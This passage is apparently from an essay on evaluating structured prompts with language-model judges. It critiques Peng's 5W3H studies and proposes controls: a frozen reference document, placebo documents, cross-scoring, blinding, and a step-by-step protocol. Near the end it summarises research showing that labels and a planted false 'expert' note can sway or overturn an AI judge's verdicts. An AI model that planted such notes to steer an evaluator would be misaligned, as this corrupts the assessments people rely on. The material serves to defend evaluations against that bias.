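The claim about uniformity is weaker. Peng measured how much the three models' composite scores differed on each task. For short prompts, the average standard deviation was 0.160 in Chinese and 0.290 in Japanese, the lowest of the four versions in both languages. In English it was 0.778, higher than for raw or expanded prompts and close to the 0.806 for detailed ones. Peng describes the finding as holding in all three languages, but it appears only in Chinese and Japanese.

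Even where the scores are uniform, the cause is unclear. Averages of 4.7 or 4.8 on a five-point scale leave little room for models to differ. The three models may have written much the same guide for an unspecified reader, as Peng believes, or each may have served the likely reader well. Peng also cites the wider spread of goal-alignment scores in Chinese, 0.655, as a sign that the models inferred different intents from the same short prompt. But in English and Japanese, short prompts had the smallest spread on that measure too.

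### The missing gold-intent card

Peng acknowledges the study's central limitation, which is that it had no gold-intent card (a statement of what the user wants, defined independently of all four prompts). Without one, part of the structured prompts' advantage may come from "richer specification content available to the judge".

This limitation and dual inflation bias the comparison in opposite directions. The comparison understates what detailed prompts achieve if short prompts are judged leniently because they leave little to violate, and overstates it if the judge rewards details because it can recognise them. Both could happen in the same study on different tasks, and the published averages show only the net result.

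The problem is worst for the expanded prompts. Suppose the parents sent the short Tokyo request, and the expander added that the readers are young couples travelling in spring. The tested model would write for young couples, and the judge would compare the guide with the expander's text and give it a 5, without considering whether it suited the parents. In practice a user could correct the expansion before sending it, but nobody did in this experiment.

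Detailed and expanded prompts did not differ significantly on goal alignment in any language (p = 0.812, 0.633 and 0.772). Peng concludes that a user who writes one sentence gets about the same alignment as one who specifies all eight answers, and considers this the most useful result in practice. But the judge measured the two against different texts, one written by hand and one made up by a model, which undermines the comparison.

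The conclusion would be too strong even under a single standard, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. A rough 95% interval for the difference in Chinese scores, calculated from the published standard deviations as if the outputs were independent, runs from 0.03 points in favour of the expanded prompts to 0.25 against them. A deficit of 0.25 would nearly equal the 0.26-point advantage of detailed prompts over short ones, which Peng treats as a real improvement.

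### Other things that changed with the prompt

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7 for short prompts and 0 for the rest. Peng says this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of structure. The setting used for the Chinese outputs is also uncertain, because the first study reports 0 throughout, while the second reports the same Chinese averages with 0.7 for short prompts.

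DeepSeek-V3 wrote the expansions, answered the prompts and judged the answers. Peng checked for self-preference in the first study by leaving out DeepSeek's own outputs. The advantage of detailed prompts over short ones grew, with scores of 4.408 and 4.050. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the advantage, but the standard still changed with the prompt, because the judge scored Qwen's and Kimi's outputs against whichever prompt each model had received.

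The raw and detailed prompts should be the fairest comparison, since both are meant to state the same requirements and the judge's standard should hardly change. Detailed prompts scored higher by 0.51 points in Chinese, 1.78 in English and 1.04 in Japanese. Gaps that large suggest that the JSON in the raw prompts did cause trouble, and Peng notes that some models replied in JSON instead of prose. But the gap can't all be attributed to layout, because the raw prompts in the first study also had simplified content. The sample raw prompt, about electric cars in China, gives no period or place in its separate fields, while its detailed counterpart asks for 2024 data and a forecast of three to five years.

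Peng is also the founder and chief executive of Lateni, whose platform turns short requests into eight-part prompts. That is a reason for outside researchers to replicate the results, especially the finding that favours automatic expansion. The prompts, outputs and scores are public, so others could rescore the outputs.

### Whether the third study repaired the design

The first study had the same gap, and in it Peng recommended that future studies include a gold-intent document for each task, written before the prompts. The second and third studies, both from the same month, did not include these documents.

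The third, *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0. Qwen-Max expanded the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 served only as the judge. The 3,240 outputs included some from two other prompt formats, CO-STAR and RISEN. Average goal alignment was 4.463 for short prompts, 4.683 for detailed ones, 4.930 for expanded ones, 4.978 for CO-STAR and 4.983 for RISEN.

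This time Peng ran a proper equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than a margin, here 0.2 points. The expanded prompts and the two other formats passed. The reported test did not compare detailed prompts with expanded ones, the pair from the earlier claim, whose average scores differ by 0.247. Peng also concedes that the formats may look equal only because nearly every output got a 5. A later study, *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026), gives reason to distrust those 5s. When two people rated 25 outputs that the same judge had scored 5 in that study, their ratings averaged 3.12.

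It is unclear what the judge compared these outputs with. In the methods, Peng writes that the judge received the original task description and the first 8,000 characters of the output. If so, the judge applied the same inferred standard to all the conditions, and a higher score means that the output better suits the user it inferred from a one-line request. The scores would then reveal little about how well the output fits details only the user knows. In the limitations, however, Peng writes that the study also evaluated the structured conditions against their richer specifications, and that the lack of a gold-intent reference matters more in this study than in the earlier ones.

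One result suggests that the judge used the expanded prompts. GPT-4o's Japanese outputs averaged 4.950 with short prompts and 4.600 with expanded ones. The judge noted missing figures and visual elements, which according to Peng the expanded prompts had explicitly requested. Peng concludes that eight-part prompts can overload a model. But scores would also drop if the judge penalised outputs for missing things that only the expanded prompts requested.

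The judge could also miss a cost table at the end of a 1,350-word guide, because the 8,000-character limit cuts off English text after roughly 1,300 words.

In one part of the third study, fifty people each brought their own task and rated their satisfaction with the results out of 5, so no judge had to guess what they wanted. The average was 3.16 with a one-sentence prompt, 3.66 with an expanded prompt, and 4.04 after they had corrected the expansion. But each person tried the three versions in that order on the same task, and Peng accepts that practice almost certainly accounts for some of the improvement. Varying the order between participants would have made this the best evidence in the series.

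Later citations leave out these doubts. *Intent Signal Theory* (Peng, 2026) describes the second study as showing that the advantage of structured prompts "survives translation across three languages", although the short prompts had scored higher in two of them.

### What a common reference document would have shown

Peng could have written a reference document for each task first, derived all four prompts from the same intent, and shown the judge that document with every output. The judge would then have asked the same questions about spring, first-time visitors and the cost table for every Tokyo guide, whichever prompt had produced it.

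A higher score for the detailed prompts would then mean that they conveyed that intent better. If the short prompts scored as well, the models must have inferred most of what mattered, and filling in eight answers would not have been worth the effort for those tasks. The English and Japanese results might have reversed, or might have shown that the detailed prompts really do make outputs worse.

The judge could measure dual inflation by scoring the short prompts' outputs twice, once with the prompt alone and once with the document. Any drop in the second score would be the size of the inflation. The document would also provide the first real test of the expanded prompts, because an expansion that added the wrong readers would lose points.

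The study still couldn't have credited the eight-part format itself. A plain paragraph containing the same facts might have done just as well.

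## Experiments that separate conveyance from the judge's information

To measure the effect of a detailed prompt, an evaluator has to vary the prompt and the judge's information independently. Let S(p, j) be the mean score when the tested model gets prompt *p* and the judge gets information *j*, where 0 means short and 1 means detailed. For the Tokyo task, S(0, 1) is the mean score of guides written from the one-line request when the judge has read the full description.

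An evaluator who shows the judge each guide with its own prompt measures only S(0, 0) and S(1, 1). In this notation, the earlier split of the difference between them becomes:

S(1, 1) − S(0, 0) = [S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)] + [S(0, 1) − S(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the prompt effect, with the judge's information held fixed. The second is the information effect, with the guides held fixed.

### A worked example with all four scores

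Suppose an evaluator collects all four scores for the Tokyo task, out of 5. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge has the short prompt | Judge has the full description |
|---|---|---|
| Guides from the short prompt | S(0, 0) = 4.4 | S(0, 1) = 3.0 |
| Guides from the detailed prompt | S(1, 0) = 4.2 | S(1, 1) = 4.6 |

Judging each guide with its own prompt gives a gain of 4.6 − 4.4 = 0.2, which suggests that the extra detail was hardly worth typing. The split gives a different picture:

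Prompt effect: 4.6 − 3.0 = 1.6

Information effect: 3.0 − 4.4 = −1.4

The detailed prompt helped a great deal, but the benefit barely shows because the judge was so lenient when it had only the short prompt.

The evaluator could also split the difference using S(1, 0):

S(1, 1) − S(0, 0) = [S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)] + [S(1, 1) − S(1, 0)] = −0.2 + 0.4

Now the prompt seems to do slight harm and the judge's information seems to help. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the benefit of the detailed prompt depends on what the judge knows. For example, the paragraph on transit cards earns credit only from a judge who knows the readers need it. Statisticians call the difference between the two prompt effects, 1.6 − (−0.2) = 1.8, an interaction.

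The right figure for measuring conveyance is 1.6, because only a judge who knows the intent can assess how well a guide fits it. S(1, 0) is still worth collecting because it shows whether the detailed prompt made the guides worse in ways any reader would notice, such as clumsy writing.

An evaluator could also average the two orders of subtraction, as Kumar and colleagues did with their Shapley values. Here that gives a prompt effect of 0.7 and an information effect of −0.5. But half of the 0.7 comes from a judge who couldn't know what the blogger wanted. Averages like this also depend on what else the experiment varies. When Kumar and colleagues included a fourth factor, whether the judge was a language model or a simpler checking program, the source passages' contribution to the share of errors found fell from about 32 percentage points to 10.5.

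Malaviya and colleagues didn't measure S(1, 0), so nobody can check the earlier split of GPT-4o's gain against the other order of subtraction.

### Separating the facts from their form

The prompt effect still combines two changes. Compared with the one-line request, Peng's detailed Tokyo prompt adds facts, such as the season and the readers' ages, and it also puts everything under eight headings. To separate these, the evaluator needs a third prompt that states the same facts without the headings. It might read:

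Write a 5-day Tokyo travel guide with major attractions, budget information and transport tips, for a beginners' travel blog. The readers are urban professionals aged 25 to 35 who have never been to Japan and will go in spring. Start with an overview and end with closing tips, keep the tone enthusiastic, and use 1,200–1,500 words. Cover at least five attractions, leave out any that have closed, and include a cost table.

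This paragraph and the detailed prompt are information-matched if they state the same facts and requirements and differ only in form. Writing *m* for the plain paragraph, the prompt effect splits again:

S(1, 1) − S(0, 1) = [S(1, 1) − S(m, 1)] + [S(m, 1) − S(0, 1)]

If the guides from the plain paragraph averaged 4.5 in the invented example, the form would account for 4.6 − 4.5 = 0.1 of the 1.6 gain and the facts for 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5. A company selling a prompt format could not then attribute the whole gain to its headings.

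Truly matched prompts are hard to write. Putting the heading "Purpose (Why)" above the words "travel blog" adds information, because it implies that publication is the aim and not just the setting. Stating the word limit twice makes it seem more important. To check a match, someone who hasn't seen the original list of facts can write down everything each prompt asks for, and the evaluator can compare the two lists.

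If the judge reads the detailed prompt, it may reward guides for repeating the prompt's phrases, which would favour that prompt even under a fixed standard. Giving the judge a separate reference document, worded differently, makes this less likely.

### Delivering the same facts in different ways

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran a large experiment that varied how prompts deliver the same content. They split each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces called shards. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving word problems. One problem asks how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add the rates and the target.

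In the full condition, the model gets the original instruction. In the concatenated condition, it gets all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, a second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times per condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Laban and Hayashi scored each task the same way in every condition, mostly by running the code or comparing the answer with a key, so no information effect could affect the comparison.

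Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95.1% of those in the full condition. The figure was 86–92% for smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which seem to cope less well with rewording. Scores in the sharded condition averaged 39% lower than in the full condition. The concatenated condition tests whether splitting the instructions lost some of the facts. Because models did nearly as well with the list as with the original, most of the drop must come from spreading the facts over several turns.

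Laban and Hayashi tried two more conditions with two of the models. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks:

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | One shard per turn, then a last message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
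| Snowball | One new shard per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The last message in the recap condition contains every fact, as the concatenated prompt does, but it comes after a conversation, and GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower in that condition. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer before they have all the facts and then rely too much on those early attempts.

For a single message, like the Tokyo request, the change of form made little difference on average, but larger effects on individual tasks can cancel out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's concatenated scores were 100.4% of its full scores across the six tasks, but its score fell from 93.9 to 81.5 on database queries and rose from 45.6 to 53.3 on captions for data tables.

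The form of the request mattered more in *SCB* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversation. Moving from the full to the concatenated condition changed the accuracy of four commercial systems by +11.6, +2.2, +7.7 and −5.0 percentage points. One of them, GPT-4o Realtime, scored 70.0% with the full request, 81.6% with the concatenated one and 76.6% with the sharded one, so spreading the facts over several turns appears to help if the baseline is the full request but to hurt if it is the concatenated one.

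Some researchers use the concatenated score to check that splitting preserved the information. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), it must be at least 80% of the full score. Such a threshold can catch badly damaged prompts, but it can't show that two prompts match. A prompt could lose a fact that the model would have guessed anyway and still pass, or keep every fact in an awkward form and fail. Dropping the failures would also bias a study of form, because form may matter most on those tasks. Comparing the texts avoids both problems.

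These experiments don't show how much eight headings would improve a travel guide. Nearly all the tasks have answers that can be checked by a program or against a key, and the users are simulated. Later models may also handle gradual delivery better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the multi-turn gap, and notes that the sample of about 100 instructions per task limits the precision of the estimates.

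### Removing one part of the intent at a time

Peng's study of May 2026 takes the opposite approach, removing one part of a complete prompt to see what the model does without it. Peng used 30 tasks, ten each from travel, business analysis and technical documentation. Each task had a full prompt with eight parts and seven shortened versions, each missing a different part other than the "what". Six models answered in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese, which made 12 model-language pairs and 30 × 8 × 12 = 2,880 outputs.

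Peng had DeepSeek-V3 judge every output in three passes, disclosing information to it in stages. In the first pass, it scored holistic goal alignment from 1 to 5 without knowing which part of the prompt, if any, was missing. In the second, it compared the output with the full prompt and scored fidelity to each part as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the third, it checked whether the removal had caused the expected kind of failure. This order keeps later information from affecting earlier scores.

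The total fidelity of an output is

F = Σ *wᵢfᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the score for part *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, which depends on the task. Every version of a task has the same standard, namely the full prompt, so the fidelity scores measure a prompt effect without the confusion of the earlier 5W3H studies.

Of the 1,440 Chinese outputs, 370 (25.7%) got a perfect 5 for goal alignment although their fidelity was below 0.8. Among the 634 English outputs with both scores, the share was 58.6%. In one technical task, the shortened prompt didn't name the audience, and the output got a 5 even though it missed the intended audience completely.

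The judge had less information when it gave the 5, so the score may not be a sign of carelessness. Peng says that the judge wasn't told the condition, but not which description of the task it was given. If it was given nothing about the audience, a 5 was reasonable, and the two scores differ partly because the judge had different information each time.

Two people also rated 60 of the outputs without knowing the condition or the judge's scores. They gave an average of 3.12 to 25 outputs with a perfect holistic score but low fidelity, 1.88 points below the judge's average. But they also gave an average of only 3.90 to 15 outputs that the judge had rated highly on both measures, so 1.10 points of the difference may reflect stricter raters. That would leave about 0.8 points for the gaps the judge had missed.

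The raters agreed no better than chance on the holistic score, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.006. The judge's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.695 for fidelity and 0.251 for the holistic score. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the holistic score, because the judge gave 49 of the 60 outputs a 5, which left little variation to correlate. Both raters were research collaborators, and one already knew the eight-part format.

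### What counted as recovering an omission

Peng also examined how often models make up for a missing part. Of the 2,520 outputs from shortened prompts, 795 (31.5%) counted as recoveries. An output counted if its total fidelity was at least 0.7, whether or not it supplied the missing part. With eight equally weighted parts, a guide that met seven and entirely missed the removed one would score 7/8, or 0.875, and still count. The 31.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models supplied the missing part.

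Peng acknowledges that the classification is also partly circular, because it sorts outputs by the same fidelity score it is supposed to explain. Compared with the full prompt, fidelity was 0.118 higher on average among the recoveries and 0.061 lower among the rest. Peng calls the increase "super-recovery", but some of it would appear by chance, because outputs that happened to score high after the removal were more likely to be classified as recoveries.

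Across both groups, the published averages imply that removing a part lowered fidelity by less than 0.01. Completely losing one of eight equal parts would lower it by 0.125. Either the models recovered nearly all of the removed part, or the score is barely sensitive to its absence.

The paper's sample prompt suggests one reason. It requests a five-day guide to New York for first-time and returning tourists, including solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends. Deleting this list of tourists removes very little, since almost any guide would suit someone on it. Travel tasks did have the highest recovery rate, at 51.4%, against 22.7% for business and 20.5% for technical tasks.

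A default answer can also satisfy a requirement that nobody could have inferred. Peng had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 judge, from the title and subject area alone, whether each part of a task could be inferred. They judged the location in travel tasks to be inferable in 10% of cases, yet 85% of the outputs produced without it counted as recoveries. To test whether models infer intent, an evaluator therefore needs requirements that a typical answer would fail, such as the parents' August dates.

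Using the full prompt as the reference also has drawbacks. A model that received the full prompt saw the exact text that the judge would check, so it could score well by repeating it. Peng's own platform produced the full prompts, so high fidelity shows that an output matches the platform's text, but not whether it would satisfy a person who wanted a New York guide.

### An irrelevant document for the judge

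Giving the judge a reference document does more than tell it the intent. It also gives the judge a longer text to read and suggests that there is something to check. An evaluator can measure this by giving the judge an irrelevant document of the same length, with the same instructions. Writing *x* for this placebo, the information effect becomes

S(0, 1) − S(0, 0) = [S(0, 1) − S(0, x)] + [S(0, x) − S(0, 0)]

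The first bracket is the effect of the document's content, and the second is the effect of having any document at all.

Kumar and colleagues ran a control of this kind on answers that models had written from retrieved passages. People had already marked the errors. The judge saw no passages, the right ones, or passages of the same length that belonged to another answer:

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
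|---|---|---|
| No passages | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's passages | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right passages | 92.3% | 7.5 |

An evaluator who counted only the errors found would conclude that the wrong passages gave about half the benefit of the right ones. The false complaints show that the judge was objecting to more of the text, and some of its objections happened to match real errors. The result comes from one judge, and the figure of 12.4 comes from a larger set of error-free answers than the other two, so the comparison is approximate.

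Those passages were wrong but plausible. The equivalent for the Tokyo guide would be a description of someone else's trip, and a judge might mark the guide down for not following it. That would test whether the judge relies on any specification it receives. To test the effect of extra text alone, the evaluator could use a plainly unrelated document, such as a brief for a report on electric cars, and tell the judge in every condition that the document may not be relevant.

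### Scoring every guide against every specification

If a study has several detailed prompts, the judge can score each output against the specification behind every one of them. Suppose the parents also write a full description of their August trip. The scores, again invented, might be:

| | Judged for the blogger | Judged for the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Guides from the short prompt | 3.0 | 2.6 |
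| Guides from the blogger's prompt | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Guides from the parents' prompt | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Each detailed prompt leads to better guides for the person who wrote it and worse ones for the other. Better writing alone couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise a guide's scores in both columns. Nor could a lenient specification, because it would raise every score in its column. To get one figure that is free of both influences, the evaluator can average each prompt's lead over the other under its own specification:

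[(4.6 − 2.2) + (4.4 − 2.0)] / 2 = 2.4

Cross-scoring would also catch a bad automatic expansion, such as one that turned the parents into young couples.

### Hiding which prompt produced the output

A judge that knows which prompt produced a guide may expect the detailed prompt to do better. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested how much labels can influence a judge. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each response had a label, a sentence giving its supposed date or author. They then swapped the labels and kept everything else the same.

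GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, but 42% when the labels were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was credited to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as a human's work and the second as a language model's, and 61% when the labels were swapped. People had written all the responses, so some of the labels were false.

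None of the judges' written justifications mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, so an evaluator can't detect the bias by reading a judge's reasons. Each test used only 100 pairs, so some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance. The shifts are also net changes, in which opposite switches cancel out, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the net figures show.

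An output can reveal its condition even after the label is removed. A guide from the eight-part prompt may have a section for each heading, and in Peng's earlier experiments some models answered JSON prompts in JSON. A judge that recognises the format can infer the condition as if it had read the label. *The Silent Judge* didn't test such clues, so they could influence the judge less than an explicit sentence does.

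Telling the judge to disregard such clues only partly works. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code and inspect files to check an agent's work. One false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge would otherwise have got right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average was 18%, and a warning not to trust earlier reviews reduced it to 5%. In a related test, a note that named a source but claimed nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. Claims about quality are therefore the main danger, so the judge's instructions should never call a prompt "improved" or "optimised".

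To hide the format, the evaluator can put all the outputs into one layout before judging. But layout may be part of what the person wants, as with the blogger's cost table. A script can check the original guides for the table and the word count, while the judge scores everything else from the reformatted versions.

The evaluator can test whether this worked by asking someone to guess which prompt each guide came from. If the choice is between the short and the detailed prompt, good guesses are unavoidable, because a guide full of cherry blossom probably came from the prompt that mentioned spring. Removing that clue would remove what the study is meant to measure. The plain paragraph and the eight-part prompt make a better test because both mention spring. If the guesser can still tell their guides apart, the form probably reveals the condition.

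### A minimal protocol

An evaluator can combine these controls without a very large study. Running 60 tasks with three prompts, three times each on one model, produces 540 outputs, as many as in the first 5W3H study. Scoring each output twice, with different information each time, takes 1,080 judgments, plus some for the placebo.

1. Get the intent from the person who asked, and freeze a reference document before writing any prompts. This rules out a standard that someone has fitted to a favoured prompt or output.

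2. List the facts and requirements in the document. Write a short prompt, a plain paragraph that states everything on the list, and a structured prompt that states the same things. Have a second person check the match. This rules out extra facts as the reason for any difference between the plain and the structured prompt.

3. Run all three prompts on the same model with the same settings, several times each. This rules out differences in temperature and makes it unlikely that a few lucky outputs decide the result. In Laban and Hayashi's tests with full instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) was 17.8 points at a temperature of 1 and 2.8 points at 0.

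4. Remove all labels, put the outputs into one layout, shuffle them, and check whether a guesser can tell the plain prompt's outputs from the structured prompt's. If the guesser can't, the judge is unlikely to be rewarding a format it recognises.

5. Score every output once with the short prompt and once with the reference document, in separate calls and with identical instructions. This keeps the judge's information from passing as conveyance.

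6. Score a random sample of the outputs with an irrelevant document of the same length. This rules out the mere presence of a document as the reason for the change in scores.

7. Publish the mean for every combination of prompt and information, and calculate the differences task by task, with confidence intervals. Report S(m, 1) − S(0, 1) as the effect of the facts and S(1, 1) − S(m, 1) as the effect of the form. If the evaluator commits to these two differences beforehand, nobody can pick the order of subtraction that flatters a prompt.

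8. Ask the person who made the request to choose between some of the outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. If their choices match the judge's, it is less likely that the judge has been faithfully applying a mistaken document.
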